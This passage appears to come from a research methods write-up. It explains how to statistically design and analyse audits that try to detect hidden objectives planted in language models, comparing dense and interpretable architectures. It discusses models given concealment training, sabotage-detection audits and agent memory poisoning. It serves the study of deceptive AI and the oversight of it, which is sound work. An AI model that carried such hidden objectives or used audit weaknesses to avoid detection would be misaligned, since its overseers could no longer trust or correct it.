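Time to discovery can distinguish two models even when auditors eventually find the objective in both. If they find it after 20 minutes in one model and 80 minutes in the other, scoring only whether they found it within 90 minutes would show a tie. Some auditors never find it, though. Recording their time as 90 minutes would understate how hard the model was to audit, and leaving them out would be worse. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, handles these audits correctly by treating them as "not found by 90 minutes".

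Auditors also don't know when they have succeeded, so they can't record the time of discovery themselves. Shenoy and colleagues solved this by having auditors write down their current guesses, and how likely each was to be right, after 30, 60 and 90 minutes of active work. The time of discovery could then be the first checkpoint at which an auditor's main conclusion is correct and stays correct until the end. Time is a poor main outcome for comparing architectures, though, because slow software delays discovery as much as an unreadable model does.

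The yes/no verdict is therefore the best main outcome, with grades and times as secondary ones.

### Grading the reports

At least two people should grade each conclusion without seeing the other's grade or knowing the architecture. Their raw agreement can be misleading, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects it for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

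If two graders agree on 90% of reports, that is much less impressive when nearly every audit fails. If each grader passes half of the reports, they would agree on 50% by chance, and κ is 0.8. If each passes only 10%, they would agree on 82% by chance, and κ is 0.44.

Experiments with AI auditors produce so many reports that organisers will want an AI grader. Shenoy and colleagues graded every report with two prompts and had people decide the 144 of 1,059 grades on which the two disagreed. This saves a lot of work, but it can't catch errors where both prompts produce the same wrong grade.

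*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns that ordinary statistical tests on an AI grader's raw scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when the grader agreed almost perfectly with people, probably because a very consistent grader has little random error to mask a small bias, so the bias looks like a real difference. For example, AI graders tend to favour long and confident answers. If auditors of the interpretable model write longer conclusions because it gives them more named concepts to mention, each of their reports would score slightly higher, and over thousands of reports the difference would become statistically significant. A strict word limit on conclusions would reduce this bias.

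The remedy Arawjo recommends is prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a random sample of the reports and the analyst uses it to correct the rest. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = AI grader's pass rate on all reports + (people's pass rate − AI grader's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the AI grader passes 60% of all reports, but in a sample graded by both people and the AI, people pass 48% and the AI passes 56%. Subtracting the 8-point difference from 60% gives a corrected rate of 52%. The sample has to be random within each architecture, because the grader's bias may differ between them. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades, but a sample that small still leaves a large sampling error.

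### False alarms on clean models

Any objective reported for a clean model is a false alarm. Auditing an interpretable model might produce more false alarms than auditing a dense one, since a list of thousands of named concepts will usually contain something that looks suspicious. AuditBench can't show how often this happens, because Sheshadri and colleagues told the agent that every model had a planted behaviour.

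Auditors should therefore state a probability that the model has a hidden objective. Shenoy and colleagues similarly asked auditors for the probability that a research project had been sabotaged. When they counted any probability of 54% or more as an accusation, auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and accused 31% of the honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 30% raised these figures to 82% and 73%. The AUROC is a single score that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a guilty case gets a higher probability than one of an innocent case. Guessing scores 0.5, and these auditors scored 0.59.

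False alarms matter even more outside an experiment, where true cases may be rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged and the auditors performed as they did in the study, only about 1.6% of the projects flagged at a 50% threshold would be sabotaged.

The choice of clean cases also affects the false-alarm rate. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tests a detector for tampering with an AI agent's stored memories. Its first version measured false alarms only in sessions where someone had tampered with the memory but the attack had failed. A preregistered follow-up instead used 4,160 sessions of ordinary use. Clean models in an audit should likewise resemble the models that real auditors would encounter, and each architecture should have several, since a single one might be atypical.

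Reports on clean models can also show how often a report would pass by luck. Szablewski and colleagues estimated this "noise floor" by applying the grading for one quirk to models that had a different one. The organisers can do the same by grading each clean-model report as if the model had one of the planted objectives. If 8% of these reports would pass, a 12% success rate on planted models is hardly evidence that the audits can detect the objectives.

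### How little a few teams prove

Three of the four teams in the 2025 auditing game found the objective. This sounds like a success rate of 75%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. To find the lower limit, we look for the success rate p at which three or more successes in four would happen only 2.5% of the time:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.194

At the upper limit, the probability of three or fewer successes is 2.5%, so 1 − p⁴ = 0.025 and p ≈ 0.994.

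Comparing two models is harder still. Fisher's exact test takes the total number of successes as given and asks how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly between the models. With four teams per model, the results are:

| Teams that succeed on one model | Teams that succeed on the other | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.029 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.14 |
| 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.14 |
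| 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.49 |

The result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 only if every audit of one model succeeds and every audit of the other fails. If the true success rates were 75% and 40%, which is a large difference, this would happen in about 4% of experiments.

The number of audits per model needed to detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect it four times out of five, is approximately

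n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For 75% and 40%, this gives 31 independent audits per model. Fisher's test is stricter than the approximation behind the formula and would need about 36. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculation of this kind, and can use simulation instead when results on the two models are correlated.

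### What counts as one piece of evidence

The 31 audits have to be independent. Audits of the same model are not, because if the builders happen to plant the objective in a way that is easy to spot, every team auditing that model has an easier job. Detectability can vary widely with the training recipe even when the expression rate does not.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. If auditors examine each implanted model m times, and the results for one model have a correlation of r, the effective number of audits is

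effective number = actual number / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If four implanted models of one architecture are each audited ten times, and results from audits of the same model have a correlation of r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 40 audits are then equivalent to about 11 independent ones.

Nobody has measured r for audits like these, but an example can help us judge whether 0.3 is reasonable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers a model answering test questions, where the chance of a right answer varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. One third of the variance then comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from luck in answering them. If we replace questions with implanted models and answers with audits, r is one third. A value of 0.3 therefore means that some implants are almost impossible to find and others almost impossible to miss. That may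 be too pessimistic for models whose expression rates the builders have matched, but even at r = 0.1, the 40 audits would be worth only about 21 independent ones.

This correction can be large. On one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the figure that assumed independent questions. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the test gave only about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions would have.

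This problem is easy to overlook with AI auditors, because they can audit each implant many times, which makes m large. If they audited each of the four implants a thousand times, the 4,000 audits would count as only about 13 independent ones, and more audits of the same implants could not raise that number above 4/0.3, or 13.3. Repeating audits averages out auditor noise, which is the luck of a particular run, but not model noise, which comes from accidents in how a particular model turned out.

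AuditBench's thousands of audits give precise results for one base model, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the tools may perform differently on others.

The builders plant every objective in copies of one dense and one interpretable base model. Each base model came from a single training run, and any peculiarity of that run affects every copy. One pair of base models can therefore support a claim about that pair only, however many objectives the builders plant. A claim about the architectures in general needs several pairs. If architecture made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour either side. The chance that all of them favour the same side would then be 2/2⁵, or 6%, with five pairs and 2/2⁶, or 3%, with six. Even if every pair favoured the interpretable model, it would take six pairs to get below 5% with this test.

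### Where to spend the next audit

More teams, more objectives, more implants and more base-model pairs each reduce a different part of the error. When every pair carries the same objectives, we can write the variance of the interpretable model's measured lead as

variance = τ_B²/B + τ_O²/O + 2σ_I²/I + 2σ_A²/N

B is the number of base-model pairs and O is the number of objectives. I and N are the numbers of implants and audits for each architecture. τ_B and τ_O measure how much the true lead varies between pairs and between objectives. σ_I measures how much the success rate varies between implants for reasons specific to each implant, and σ_A measures the random variation in a single audit's result.

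The table uses invented but plausible values of 10, 10, 20 and 45 percentage points. The starting plan has two base-model pairs, each carrying the same four objectives, and 40 audits per architecture.

| Plan | Implants per architecture | Audits per architecture | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 8 | 40 | 16.6 points |
| More audits of the same models | 8 | 80 | 15.0 points |
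| Thousands of AI audits of the same models | 8 | 4,000 | 13.3 points |
| Each objective planted twice | 16 | 40 | 15.0 points |
| Eight objectives | 16 | 40 | 14.6 points |
| Four base-model pairs | 16 | 40 | 14.2 points |
| Four base-model pairs and thousands of AI audits | 16 | 4,000 | 10.1 points |

Spreading the same 40 audits over twice as many models helps at least as much as doubling the number of audits. New objectives are better than second implants of old ones because they also average out differences between objectives. New base-model pairs are better still, but they are by far the most expensive option because each pair needs its own pretraining.

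With human auditors, whose time is scarce, the organisers should give each team a different implant if they can. With AI auditors, a few dozen audits per implant are enough, and the rest of the budget should go on objectives. When a second implant of an objective is affordable, it should use a different recipe. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the models of one quirk with the training data in a different order and found that detectability hardly changed, so simply repeating the same recipe may reveal little. (That quirk was hard to detect in most of the models, which limits what the test could show.)

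### A statistical model for the results

When auditors, objectives and implants all vary, a mixed-effects model can estimate their contributions together. It has fixed effects, for the conditions the organisers want to compare, and random effects, for things they have only sampled. For a yes/no verdict, a suitable model is

log odds of success = β₀ + β₁A + β₂W + β₃AW + a + o + i

A is 1 for the interpretable model and 0 for the dense one, and W is 1 when the auditor has white-box tools. β₁ is the interpretable model's lead without the tools, β₂ is what the tools add for the dense model, and β₃ is how much more they add for the interpretable model. The random effects are the auditor's skill (a), the difficulty of the objective (o) and the peculiarities of the implant (i). If there are several base-model pairs, they need a random effect too.

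This simple version assumes that the interpretable model's lead is the same for every auditor and objective. If it isn't, the analysis will understate the uncertainty in that lead, so the analyst should let A's effect vary between auditors and between objectives wherever there are enough of them. With only one implant of each objective per architecture, the analyst can't separate the quirks of an implant from how well the objective suits the architecture, and the term i includes both.

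The unadjusted result should come before any result adjusted for the general ability of each implanted model. When *How to train your model organism* reanalysed 19 of the models that Szablewski and colleagues had made, the logit lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. Damaged models were harder to read with that tool. Adjusting for ability would make sense if the implanting had damaged one model by accident. But if the interpretable architecture itself makes models weaker or more fragile, the adjustment would remove part of the effect that the experiment is supposed to measure.

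### When the sample is small

Mixed-effects models can fail when there are only a few objectives and a few dozen audits. The standard fitting method often estimates the variation between objectives as exactly zero, and the analysis then treats every audit as independent. If every audit in one condition succeeds, the estimated log odds are infinite.

A Bayesian version avoids both problems by starting with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before the data arrive. *LearnLM* (2024) used Bayesian hierarchical regressions to compare AI tutors, because each participant and each expert had assessed several systems more than once. A simple version for audits is the beta-binomial model, which *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies to AI evaluations with a small number of trials per question:

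θ ~ Beta(α, β) and Y ~ Binomial(m, θ)

Each implant has its own success rate θ, drawn from a Beta(α, β) distribution, and Y is the number of successes in its m audits. The correlation between audits of the same model is r = 1/(α + β + 1), so the same two parameters determine the design effect. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar model and notes that prior information reduces the extra variability of a task with few questions.

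The disadvantage is that the prior can determine the result. For example, Fisher's test gave p = 0.14 for four successes out of four on the interpretable model and one out of four on the dense one. If the prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each model, independently of the other, the same results give a 98% probability that the interpretable model is easier to audit. That prior treats very large differences between architectures as quite likely, and one that favoured smaller differences would give a lower probability. The organisers should register the prior and show the result under at least one other.

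A permutation test requires no prior and no assumption about the data's distribution. If architecture makes no difference, swapping the "dense" and "interpretable" labels within an objective should not matter. The analyst computes the average lead for every combination of swaps and counts how many are at least as extreme as the real one. With eight objectives, there are 256 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p is 2/256, or 0.008. The permutation test is the safest choice for the main test when there are at least six objectives, but it can't separate auditor noise from model noise. The Bayesian model is more useful for separating them, and for experiments too small for any permutation test to reach significance.

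The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, is popular but less suitable. Based on his simulations, Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. If the organisers use it anyway, they should resample whole implants and auditors rather than single audits. Shenoy and colleagues resampled auditors and experiments separately. With 104 audits, their AUROC was 0.59 and its 95% interval ran from 0.37 to 0.77, so they could not show that the auditors did better than chance.

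### One affordable plan

The plan below compares two autoregressive models of about a billion weights each, one with a concept module and one without. The organisers train both on the same data, match them on loss and give them the same instruction tuning. Szablewski and colleagues made 157 model organisms of about this size in one project, so making a few dozen is realistic.

| Part of the plan | Models | Audits |
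|---|---|---|
| 12 objectives, each planted in both architectures | 24 | 1,440 by AI auditors |
| 6 clean models of each architecture | 12 | 288 by AI auditors |
| 2 other objectives in both architectures, for practice and tuning the tools | 4 | Not scored |
| Human check on two of the 12 objectives | The same models | 16 by eight teams |

Three AI auditors from different developers each examine every planted model ten times with white-box tools and ten times without them, for 60 audits per planted model. They examine each clean model four times in each condition.

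The main result is the difference in uplift, which the analyst calculates for each objective and averages over all 12. The smallest difference the plan could detect depends on how much these values vary between objectives. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 20 points. Chance variation in the audits adds at most 18 points, since each value combines four success rates based on 30 audits each. The total standard deviation is then √(20² + 18²), or about 27 points, and the average of 12 objectives has a standard error of 27/√12, or 7.8 points. The plan has 80% power to detect a difference of about 3.1 times the standard error, which is 24 points.

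That is a large difference compared with the effect of white-box tools in AuditBench, which raised success by less than 7 points on average in the group of models where they worked best. The plan would detect only a large advantage for one architecture and would miss a modest one. Ten times as many audits would lower the threshold only to 18 points, while 24 objectives with the same number of audits each would lower it to 16. Detecting a difference of 7 points would take nearly 120 objectives. If the true values vary by 30 points between objectives instead of 20, the threshold for the original plan rises to 31.

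People should grade all the conclusions. If each conclusion is a few sentences long and takes a minute to grade, two graders would each need about 29 hours to grade all 1,744. Using an AI grader and having people check only 50 reports in each of the four combinations of architecture and tools would take less of their time. But if the AI grader disagreed with people on a tenth of the reports, correcting for its errors could alone add a standard error of about 9 points, more than all other sources of error combined.

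The eight human teams follow the four-sequence crossover, with white-box tools throughout. With so few teams, only an extreme result would be statistically significant. If six teams succeeded only on the interpretable model and the other two did equally well on both, a sign test would give p = 0.03, and any weaker pattern would not be significant. The organisers should publish each team's results with exact intervals and use them to check whether human and AI auditors do better on the same model.

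Before the first scored audit, the organisers register the following:

- **Success:** the main conclusion names the objective, and both graders agree. A third blinded grader settles disagreements.
- **Main test:** a two-sided permutation test on the 12 differences in uplift, in percentage points, at the 5% level. The three AI auditors have equal weight.
- **Secondary results:** all four success rates, false alarms, the results for each AI auditor, times to discovery and the mixed-effects model. Holm's correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows, applies to all the secondary tests, including those that nobody ends up discussing.
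- **Stopping:** the audits end at the planned number. Testing the results at five equally spaced points and stopping at the first significant one would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.
- **Failed runs:** an audit that crashes because of the software starts again once. If it crashes again, it counts as a failure to find the objective.
- **Faulty models:** if anyone finds a defect in a model's training, the builders repair every affected model in both architectures and the auditors repeat those audits.

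AuditBench shows why the last rule is needed. After the first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some models sometimes continued past their own answer and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20% of the transcripts they sampled, almost all from models that had received one of the two kinds of concealment training. They traced it to a mistake in the training data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. In a comparison of two architectures, a defect like this in only one of them could give auditors a clue unrelated to readability, and organisers who had already seen the results would find it hard to decide impartially whether it mattered.
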